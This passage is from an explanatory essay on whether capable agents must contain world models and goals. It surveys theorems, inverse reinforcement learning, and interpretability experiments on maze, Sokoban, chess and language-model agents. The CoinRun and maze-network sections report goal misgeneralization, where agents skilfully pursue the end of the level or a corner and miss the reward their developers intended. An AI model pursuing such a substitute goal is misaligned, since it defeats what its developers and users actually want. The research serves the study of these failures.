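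Nayebi stresses that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks. If no bet depends on the earlier turn, the robot can forget it. If the right bet in the same test reverses between regimes, the agent's memory must distinguish the regimes. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions. But the theorem requires them only because they change what the agent should predict. It doesn't require the agent to prefer one outcome to another.

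### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues write that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. They add that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. In an earlier version of the paper, *General agents need world models* (2025), they wrote that general agents "are" world models, but they later changed "are" to "contain".

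The robot at the sticky door could pass the test with a table of eleven entries, "right" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "left" for 7 to 10. We can calculate 0.7 from this table, but the robot never predicts what the door will do. In the perfect chess table, the goal of winning is likewise recoverable but not decodable. The theorem establishes a world model that is recoverable in this sense.

A table for every possible goal would be impractical, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out. An agent with limited memory would have to compress the table, and one obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and plan with them. This is a good reason to expect real agents to use world models, but it relies on a memory limit, which Wentworth's theorem includes and the 2025 theorem doesn't. The 2025 proof also uses so few goals for each transition that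 a small table would be enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the opposing view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarize it, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations of the world. They think the success of model-free agents has largely confirmed this, but also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

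The theorem counts against the claim that a capable agent can do without information about its environment because it can always look. The robot with the eleven-entry table has to turn left or right before its first push, and it can't learn how often the door will open by looking at it. The theorem doesn't refute Brooks's weaker claim about *explicit* representations, since this robot has none.

But this also limits where the theorem applies. The room's integral controller copes with a heater of unknown strength because it can keep correcting its output. If it had to set the power in advance, it would have no basis for choosing the level. Similarly, a robot that could practise on the door before choosing a turn might do well despite starting with no knowledge of it, as long as it remembered the results. The theorem therefore applies most directly to agents that must succeed at new goals without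 practice. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to do some of their learning as they go when it isn't feasible to learn an accurate model beforehand.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) takes a position between the two. An agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, in Zhu's view, but acting well often requires implicitly capturing relevant parts of the environment. Zhu also notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

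### The goal is an input

The 2025 theorem derives a world model but takes the goal as given. Whoever questions the agent supplies a goal each time, and the policy receives it again at every step, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. The goal can remain outside the agent, like the thermostat's dial in the internal model principle.

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal.

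We can infer what the robot believes from its turns only if we know its goal. Suppose it takes "open" to mean "stay shut". It then chooses left or right according to how often the door will stay shut. That happens on 30% of pushes, so the robot switches at *k* = 3 instead of 7. We would conclude that it thinks the door opens only 30% of the time, even though it knows the door perfectly. The theorem excludes this robot because the robot would fail at the goals we set. But from the first turns alone, we couldn't tell whether it was wrong about the door or pursuing a different goal.

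## Whether success in many environments puts a goal inside the agent

The nearest counterpart for goals to the theorem of Richens and colleagues is inverse reinforcement learning in several known environments. We move an agent with a fixed but unknown goal between environments and try to infer the goal from its behavior. Theorems about this method give the conditions under which the agent's choices reveal its goal. Showing that the agent must also store the goal would require a separate argument.

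### Cheese on the left

Suppose a robot mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with a piece of cheese at the left end. The trial stops when the mouse reaches either end. The mouse's goal might be to go left or to go to the cheese. Whichever goal it has, it gets a reward of 1 for achieving it.

| Cheese | Mouse goes | "Go left" pays | "Go to the cheese" pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 |
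| Left | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a mouse's goal is either to reach the cheese or to go left. While the cheese stays on the left, anything the mouse does satisfies both goals equally, so even a million trials wouldn't tell us which one it has. We can find out in a single trial by moving the cheese to the right.

That trial distinguishes the two goals but doesn't rule out a mixture of them. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of *a* for going left and *b* for reaching the cheese. With the cheese on the right, going right shows only that *b* is larger than *a*. A mouse with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 always goes to the cheese, as a pure cheese-seeker would, but goes left when there is no cheese.

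The mouse also has to succeed in each environment, not just on average. If the cheese is on the right in only 5 trials out of 100, a mouse that always goes left still reaches it 95% of the time.

### One environment

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their basic case, there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and we know the environment and the agent's whole policy, which is optimal. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the agent collects from state *s* onwards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ below 1 for every step of delay. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition for a reward to fit the policy: in every state, the agent's action must lead to states with at least as high an average *V* as any other action would.

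Many rewards meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal. If two rewards meet the condition, so does their sum. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it can't choose between "go left" and "go to the cheese" for the mouse, because both favour going left by the same margin.

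Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated the exact size of the ambiguity for an agent that takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values, divided by a constant λ. We know λ, γ, the transition probabilities *P* and the exact policy π. Then we can pick *any* function *v* of the state, and the reward

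*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

produces exactly the observed policy. (The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.) With 20 states and five actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 80 independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 20 remain free.

Cao and colleagues explain that an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads. A mouse might go left because it likes turning left or because it likes what is there, and we can't tell which from its behavior in a single environment.

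### Several environments

Moving the cheese separates the value of turning left from the value of the cheese. Let λ = 1, and suppose the mouse goes left in 95% of trials when the cheese is on the left and in 27% when it is on the right. The log odds of going left are then about 3 and −1. If turning left is worth *x* and the cheese is worth *y*, then *x* + *y* = 3 and *x* − *y* = −1, so *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. We can work out how strong these preferences are because the mouse's choices are partly random. A perfectly optimal mouse with the same preferences would go to the cheese every time, and we would learn only that *y* is larger than *x*.

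Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two environments is enough to determine its whole reward, up to adding a constant, if the reward is the same in both. The environments must have different transition probabilities or discount factors, and they must differ enough that no non-trivial change in the states' values could explain the behaviour in both. Our two corridors don't quite meet this condition, because every trial begins at the starting point, so adding a fixed reward for being there wouldn't change the mouse's behaviour.

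Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches a person behave optimally in a series of tasks with the same states, actions and discount factor. The person has a hidden reward that depends only on the state and stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For example, a driver's courtesy to pedestrians belongs to the hidden reward, and the wish to park belongs to the task reward. They show that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

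If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward quickly. To measure the value of the cheese, it lets the demonstrator either stay with the cheese and take a known penalty or leave for a place worth 0. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it is between −1 and 1. The demonstrator stays when there is no penalty, leaves when the penalty is 0.5, and stays when it is 0.25. After these three demonstrations, the value must be between 0.25 and 0.5. After ten, the range is about 0.002 wide. The learner can test every state in the same task, so more states don't require more demonstrations.

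A learner is not guaranteed to identify the reward if someone else chooses the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the behavior it saw the first time and perform perfectly without learning anything more about the reward. Success in many environments therefore reveals a goal only if each alternative goal would require different behavior in at least one of them.

### What stays undetermined

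An earlier paper by Amin and Singh, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguishes ambiguity that well-chosen environments can remove from *representational* ambiguity, which is unavoidable. For example, moving the cheese shows whether an agent is heading left or heading for the cheese. But adding 5 to the reward in every state never changes what an optimal agent does, so no environment can reveal whether it was added.

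The ambiguity is larger if rewards can depend on transitions between states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes in reward that leave various kinds of behaviour the same. One is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where a trial ends. For example, we could add 1 to the mouse's reward for each step towards the cheese and subtract 1 for each step away. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that starts four steps away collects 4 extra by the time it arrives, whatever route it takes, so its best route is the same as if we rewarded it only on arrival.

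Shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment with the same discount factor, so moving the mouse between such environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. Amin et al. and Cao et al. avoid it by excluding rewards that depend on where an action leads.

Such rewards also make it risky to apply what we learned in one environment to another. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time, and the mouse's choices show that a pull is worth 1 on average. Cheese could be worth 2 and an empty tray 0, or cheese could be worth −10 and an empty tray 12, since both pairs average 1. If someone adjusts the lever to deliver cheese 60% of the time, a pull is worth 1.2 with the first pair and −1.2 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can imply any value for an action. Here, also watching the mouse use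 the adjusted lever would reveal what cheese and an empty tray are worth, because two averages determine two unknowns.

All these results also assume that we know how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Suppose the mouse wants the cheese but can't detect that it is at the right end, and goes left out of habit. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour will conclude that the mouse wants to go left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when inference assumes perfect optimality, any departure from that assumption can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Inference based on a standard model of noisy choice is more robust and tolerates, for instance, a wrong estimate of the noise.

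Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner looking for the simplest combined account of an agent's reward and behaviour always faces degenerate solutions. For example, a mouse that always reaches the cheese might want it and choose well, or hate it and reliably pick the worst option by its own standard.

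### A table that passes

Even if all their assumptions hold, these theorems show only that someone who knows the environments and how the agent chooses could recover its goal. Saying that the mouse succeeds already assumes a standard of success, such as reaching the cheese. The theorems add that no materially different standard would fit the mouse's behavior as well. They treat the agent as a function from situations to actions, so they can't distinguish between agents that compute the same function in different ways.

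A table with two entries would pass the corridor test: "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". Cheese appears in the table only as something the mouse sees. Like the perfect chess table, the table contains nothing that stands for the goal.

### How large the table gets

A real agent has limited memory, and tables grow quickly. Suppose the mouse moves up, down, left or right in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. If the cheese is always on the same square, the table needs 99 entries, one for each other square the mouse could be on. If the cheese can be on any square, the table needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. Walls can go in 180 places between neighbouring squares, so there are 2¹⁸⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴) possible layouts. A table for all of them would need about 1.5 × 10⁵⁸ entries, including some for mazes where walls seal off the cheese.

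A planner can handle every layout with one short program. The program writes 0 on the square with the cheese, 1 on every square one step away, 2 on every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the mouse. The mouse then steps to a square with a lower number. The program needs the current map, room for 100 numbers, and an instruction about where to write the 0, which specifies the goal.

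So if a mouse of ordinary size takes the shortest route in every maze, it isn't using the full table. We would need several more premises to conclude that it has a planner and a stored goal.

The memory limit has to constrain training, but a table covering a million training mazes would take up only about 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on any laptop. The mouse therefore has to succeed in mazes it never met in training, and training has to find a compact solution that works in those mazes instead of memorising the training mazes.

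There must also be no short rule that finds the cheese without planning. If the maze has no internal walls, the rule "if the cheese is further left, go left", along with similar rules for the other three directions, works for all 9,900 combinations. It needs only a signal of how far off target the mouse is. In a maze with no loops, a mouse that keeps one paw on the right-hand wall eventually passes through every square, so it finds the cheese without a map. We could rule out wall-following by limiting the time.

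But the mouse needs enough time to plan. A table gives an answer in one step, whereas the planner may have to number 100 squares before each move. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* makes a similar point about machine learning. Agents that learn a policy directly from rewards don't divide neatly into a world model, an objective and a planner, and they may do very badly under a new reward. Developers still favour them because they need much less computation to run, since most of it happens during training. A tight memory limit therefore favours planning, while a tight limit on running time favours something closer to a table.

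Even a planner doesn't need to store its goal separately. If the mouse only ever looks for cheese, "start counting at the cheese" can be a fixed part of its program.

### When the goal changes

Suppose the mouse has to handle 50 mazes and 20 goals. It could store 1,000 policies, one for each combination, or it could store 50 maps, 20 goals and one planner. With a single goal, it needs only the 50 maps and a planner with that goal built in, so a separate goal variable saves no storage. The theorems above vary the environment but hold the goal fixed, which removes the main reason to store the goal separately.

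A delayed instruction gives a stronger argument. At the entrance to a long corridor, a loudspeaker names either the cheese or a bell. The mouse can't see which object is on which side until it reaches the junction at the far end. It sees the same scene there after either instruction but has to turn in different directions, so to turn correctly it must carry something down the corridor that depends on the instruction. Remembering "turn left" isn't enough, because the objects change sides between trials.

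If we replaced the mouse's entire memory at the junction with the memory it would have had after the other instruction, it would go to the other object. Its memory as a whole therefore acts as an operative goal variable. This argument doesn't depend on a size limit or on how training works. If there are 20 instructions, and any two of them require different turns in some layout, the mouse needs at least 20 distinguishable memory states.

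The mouse could avoid remembering anything by walking along the left wall for the cheese and the right wall for the bell, so that its position records the instruction. The argument also doesn't apply to a mouse with one permanent goal, which has no instruction to remember.

Keeping the map separate from the goal is useful too, because the mouse can pursue a new goal without exploring the maze again. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose taking this separation much further, with an AI system that would understand the world without preferring any outcome, on the principle that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference". This is a design aim, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training keeps understanding and preference apart.

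### When the goal shapes the map

A mouse that always seeks cheese on the same square of the same maze can store the planner's finished numbers and discard the map. It can still reach the cheese by always moving to a lower number. The goal is decodable, because we can find it by looking for the 0. But if we move only the 0, the mouse will often go to the old place, because the other numbers still lead there. These numbers combine the layout and the goal, much as the integrator's total combined the setpoint and the weather.

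Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that such mixing is normal for people and animals. Standard reinforcement learning starts with a description of the world's possible states and then adds a reward for each one. Amir and colleagues think the description and the evaluation instead develop together from the agent's goal. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are available taxis.

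In the theory of telic states, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions with equal rank form one *telic state*. For example, suppose there are six ways to walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all six belong to the same telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two telic states, the routes that pass the café and the routes that don't. A new goal therefore changes which states exist and how good each one is.

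Amir and colleagues take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, we call various objects cups because we can drink from them. Based on their theory, Amir and colleagues expect brain regions usually associated with either states or values to encode both together. They cite some supporting findings but call their predictions about the brain speculative.

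Their formal account still keeps part of the separation. For simplicity, it assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts the observations that follow its actions. The goal then determines how the predicted experiences are grouped. For example, wanting coffee changes how you group the routes to the park, but it doesn't change your model of where the streets go.

An agent with very little memory might not keep a complete map. If it only ever goes to the park, it has no reason to remember where the café is, and if it later wanted coffee, it would have to explore the streets again. The same memory limit that favors a planner can therefore leave the agent with a map that is useful for only one goal.

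## What has been found inside trained agents

Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether an agent has a lookup table, a planner or something in between, because an argument about memory limits can't show which one training produces.

Researchers have two main methods for looking for goals inside a neural network. Both use the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as the network runs. The first method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some quantity, such as the location of a goal, from the activations. If the probe works, the quantity is decodable, but the network may not use it, just as the robot drove to the kitchen whatever its maintenance log contained. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself. The second method is to overwrite some activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes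 to match, as it would if they held an operative goal variable.

### The coin and the end of the level

The first experiments measured only behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

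They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in new surroundings the agent is still competent, but at something other than what its developers rewarded. It is a real-network version of the corridor where the cheese was always on the left. Varying the coin's position in training made the failure rarer. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect coins wherever they were.

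Both results concern attributed goals. Moving the coin rules out "collect the coin" as a description of the first agent, but it doesn't show what either agent contains.

### Cheese channels in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of another of Langosco's networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and steers a mouse through randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

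In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even with walking distance held fixed. A planner that counted steps through the maze would not use straight-line distance, so this is some evidence that the network isn't simply a planner with one goal.

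Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly overlays the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are most active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place swaps were the control, and the difference shows that the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location.

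Changing one activation out of 32,768 could send the mouse past the real cheese to other parts of the maze, but this control was only partial. With no cheese in the maze, the edited network took the correct step towards the chosen square with an average probability of 0.647, or 0.695 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

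These channels technically contain an operative goal variable under the definition, since changing them sends the mouse to a correspondingly different place. I don't think this tells us much about whether the network represents a goal. The network receives a picture of the maze with the cheese in it, so the channels may just record what is in the picture, and editing them may be like showing the network cheese that isn't there. Changing the cheese position given to the two-entry table would redirect that mouse too, even though the table contains no goal.

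In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it as the network ran. The mouse then tended to ignore the cheese, often behaving as if it weren't there. If this difference measured how strongly the network favours cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but it did not.

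A similar edit for the top-right corner is harder to explain as a false perception of an object, because no object marks the corner. Mini and colleagues compared a maze with a version whose open path reached higher in that corner. Adding the difference in activations between the two mazes made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there.

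### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning without a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network played very well, and even better when it idled for a few steps at the start. This suggested that it was planning, but the evidence came only from its behavior.

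Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle itself. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. The predictions from the activations, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

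To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to finish. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way and an arrow towards the long way. The agent took the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of the same size. Making it push a box the long way was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

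Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter version on standard difficult levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to match a different direction changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in 49% of cases, or 83% if any of the three other directions counted.

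The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the agent's activations which target it would fill next, the quantity in these experiments that most resembles a goal. The probe scored 54 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, compared with 86 for box movements. Editing the activations along this probe's direction changed behaviour as intended in under 5% of cases. So the next target was partly decodable, but what the probe had found had almost no effect on the agent's behaviour.

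These edits change the plan. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still finished the level but took the worse route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Resetting the integrator's total in the heated room also had a temporary effect.

### How the network builds a route

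In a follow-up on the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them hold future paths, so the plan can be read without a probe. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the stored information in a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

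They could also read from the network's weights how it builds a route:

- Some weights switch on path squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- Others lengthen each path a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
- Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
- Where two paths compete for the same square, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both paths stayed active.

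The same components appeared in four other networks that they trained separately.

In 2024 the group concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans. In 2025 they argued that path activations act as a learned value function, and that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer. The network has candidate paths, a strength for each, and a step that picks the stronger one. This is closer to an explicit objective than anything in the other experiments here.

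But the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, even though training subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step. Short paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, so the choice depends as much on which path connects first as on a comparison between them. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be in the fixed weights that start paths at target squares, just as the maze planner's goal was in the instruction "start counting at the cheese" written into its program. A decisive test would be to make those weights respond to some other square, such as a corner, and see whether the agent, otherwise unchanged, then moves boxes there.

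### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional tree search. The engine as a whole has an explicit objective because its programmers built the search to compare moves by their predicted results. The experiments below switch off the search and study the network that proposes moves, which still plays at a high level though it processes each position only once.

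Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original, a technique called *activation patching*. If the original activations for that square held information the network needed, replacing them should lower the probability it gives the right move.

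The square where the player's second move would land (the third move of the sequence, counting the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Patching it in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the ordinary squares would lower it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the best third move 92% of the time.

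One follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers several lines of play, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles the network gets wrong by applying its final readout to earlier layers, which shows what it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and almost half ended in checkmate. Look-ahead worked much the same in these puzzles as in the solved ones. When the researchers steered the network away from the preference for safe play in its late layers, it solved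 71.7% of these puzzles.

The network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore had a readable score for outcomes that didn't determine its move. An investigator who took that score for the network's objective would have predicted the wrong move thousands of times.

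### A language model on a grid

The networks described so far each learned one game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and asked for one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and goal, did not significantly change how well the model did.

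The model did, however, sometimes go after keys it didn't need. It always fetched the key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

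They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, while linear probes stayed below 40%. The decoded goal was spread over several neighbouring squares, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. Because the goal's position varied from grid to grid, this counts as a decodable goal, though at low resolution.

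On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, while about 87% were optimal on the real map, so the decoded map predicts the moves slightly less well than the real one. The model's mistakes provide a better test. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong move would also be right on the decoded map, because in open space two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

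The probe also appears to miss part of what the model represents, because moves that didn't fit the decoded map were usually correct on the real one (87% on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest).

Intervening gave a mostly negative result. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in where the goal or the agent was, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The first is close to showing the model another grid, and the second is close to giving it another answer. As with the mouse's whole memory at the junction, something in the copied activations must depend on the goal, but the experiment doesn't isolate a variable that holds it.

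The model may have little need for such a variable, since the goal stays in the prompt, where the model can look it up again at every step. After the model had reasoned, the map became harder to decode (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%) and the next move became easier to decode.

Other researchers assess language models by their behavior alone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and measures how fully the model uses them on the whole task. The results can support an attributed goal, but not a goal in any of the internal senses.

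| Agent | What researchers could read | What editing it did | Sense supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Behaviour only | Not tried | Attributed goal |
| Maze network | Location of the cheese | Partly redirected the mouse | Operative goal variable, unless it is only a percept |
| Sokoban network | Future paths, next target | Changed the route; the next-target edit did little | Decodable plan; explicit objective arguable |
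| Chess network | Moves ahead | Weakened the best move | Decodable plan |
| Language model | Rough map and goal square | Nothing, for any single layer | Decodable goal |

### Do trained controllers grow integrators?

These agents all have a destination to reach, but the internal model principle is about regulators, and its prediction for them is sharper. Suppose we train a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one moment to the next, to regulate the heated room from the error alone. If the daily wave in the weather leaves no error, even after unannounced changes to the heater, and the network behaves linearly around that state, it must contain both an oscillator and an integrator.

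An easy test would be to feed the network an error of exactly zero once the room has settled. The network will keep producing the wave if it contains an oscillator, but the wave will die away if the network was only reacting to small errors.

There is little evidence about what trained agents represent internally. Much of the published work measures their performance, and some of it builds the internal model in by hand. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrating loop to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, to remove the permanent error they otherwise leave. The need for this loop is expected, because a policy that calculates each action from the current state alone can't keep a running total of the error.

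Wang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *DOB-Net*, gave a robot's controller a separate recurrent part to estimate past disturbances and predict future ones. *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also builds in recurrent observers and reports that they learn to estimate a valid state of the system. Both show that networks can do this kind of estimation when a designer gives them a part for it.

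The most suggestive performance result comes from astronomy, where a fast-moving mirror has to cancel vibrations in a telescope. *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning for high-contrast imaging* (2021) describes a recurrent controller trained on a single vibration whose strength and frequency changed at random. It reduced the vibration at every frequency tested, up to 1.8 Hz. An ordinary integrator amplified the vibration from 1.25 Hz upwards, much as integral control amplified the daily swing in our room. The recurrent network's weights stayed fixed, so it must have adjusted to the frequency in some other way. But it reduced the vibration without eliminating it, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains an oscillator.

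*Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) reports 100 simulations in which a learned compensator was tested on oscillating disturbances not included in its training. Its output took on the disturbances' oscillating shape, but any successful compensator's output must have that shape, whatever produces it.

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) has nearly the right set-up, with recurrent networks that learn while controlling a simple plant. But the plant in its main task is a double integrator, which, like the perfectly insulated room, already has the poles needed to follow a constant reference, so the network doesn't have to learn its own.

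*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that cycles consistently appear in the internal states of recurrent agents after training, even when an agent's memory carries over from one episode to the next. These cycles occur while the agent is interacting with its environment, so the environment could be driving them, as the outdoor thermometer drove the three-position dial. The zero-error test would distinguish cycles driven by the environment from cycles the agent generates itself.

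*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) found that its agents' internal activity predicts later success and reflects low energy, but concludes that the agents have no exact model of the world. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) argues mathematically that learning in one family of recurrent networks is an instance of the principle. This is more a reason to look for internal models in trained controllers than a report of finding them.

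One theoretical result bears more directly on goals. According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), the memory of a recurrent policy can play the role of the *co-state* in optimal control, which measures how a small change in the agent's situation would affect the value of that situation. The co-state depends on both what the agent is rewarded for and how the world responds, so, like the integrator's total, it mixes the goal with other information. In the paper's experiments, networks learned to hold this information when trained to do so, which doesn't show how often it arises without such training.

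### When a search finds nothing

If someone runs the zero-error test on a trained controller and finds no oscillator, that result does not refute the internal model principle. The linear theorem guarantees an oscillator only when all its conditions hold, including exactly zero error. If they all held, the search must have missed the oscillator.

No theorem of this kind guarantees that an agent has a goal variable, so a failed search for one could mean that it isn't there, or that the researchers looked in the wrong place or for the wrong format. Linear probes missed most of the language model's map, but a nonlinear probe found much of it. In Sokoban, the same group that failed to find any value for plans in 2024 reported something like one in the same network a year later.

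I'd therefore give little weight to a failed probe and much more to an explanation of how the network produces its behaviour. If researchers traced every turn of a capable maze-solver to a wall-following rule, they would show that the task can be done without a goal variable.

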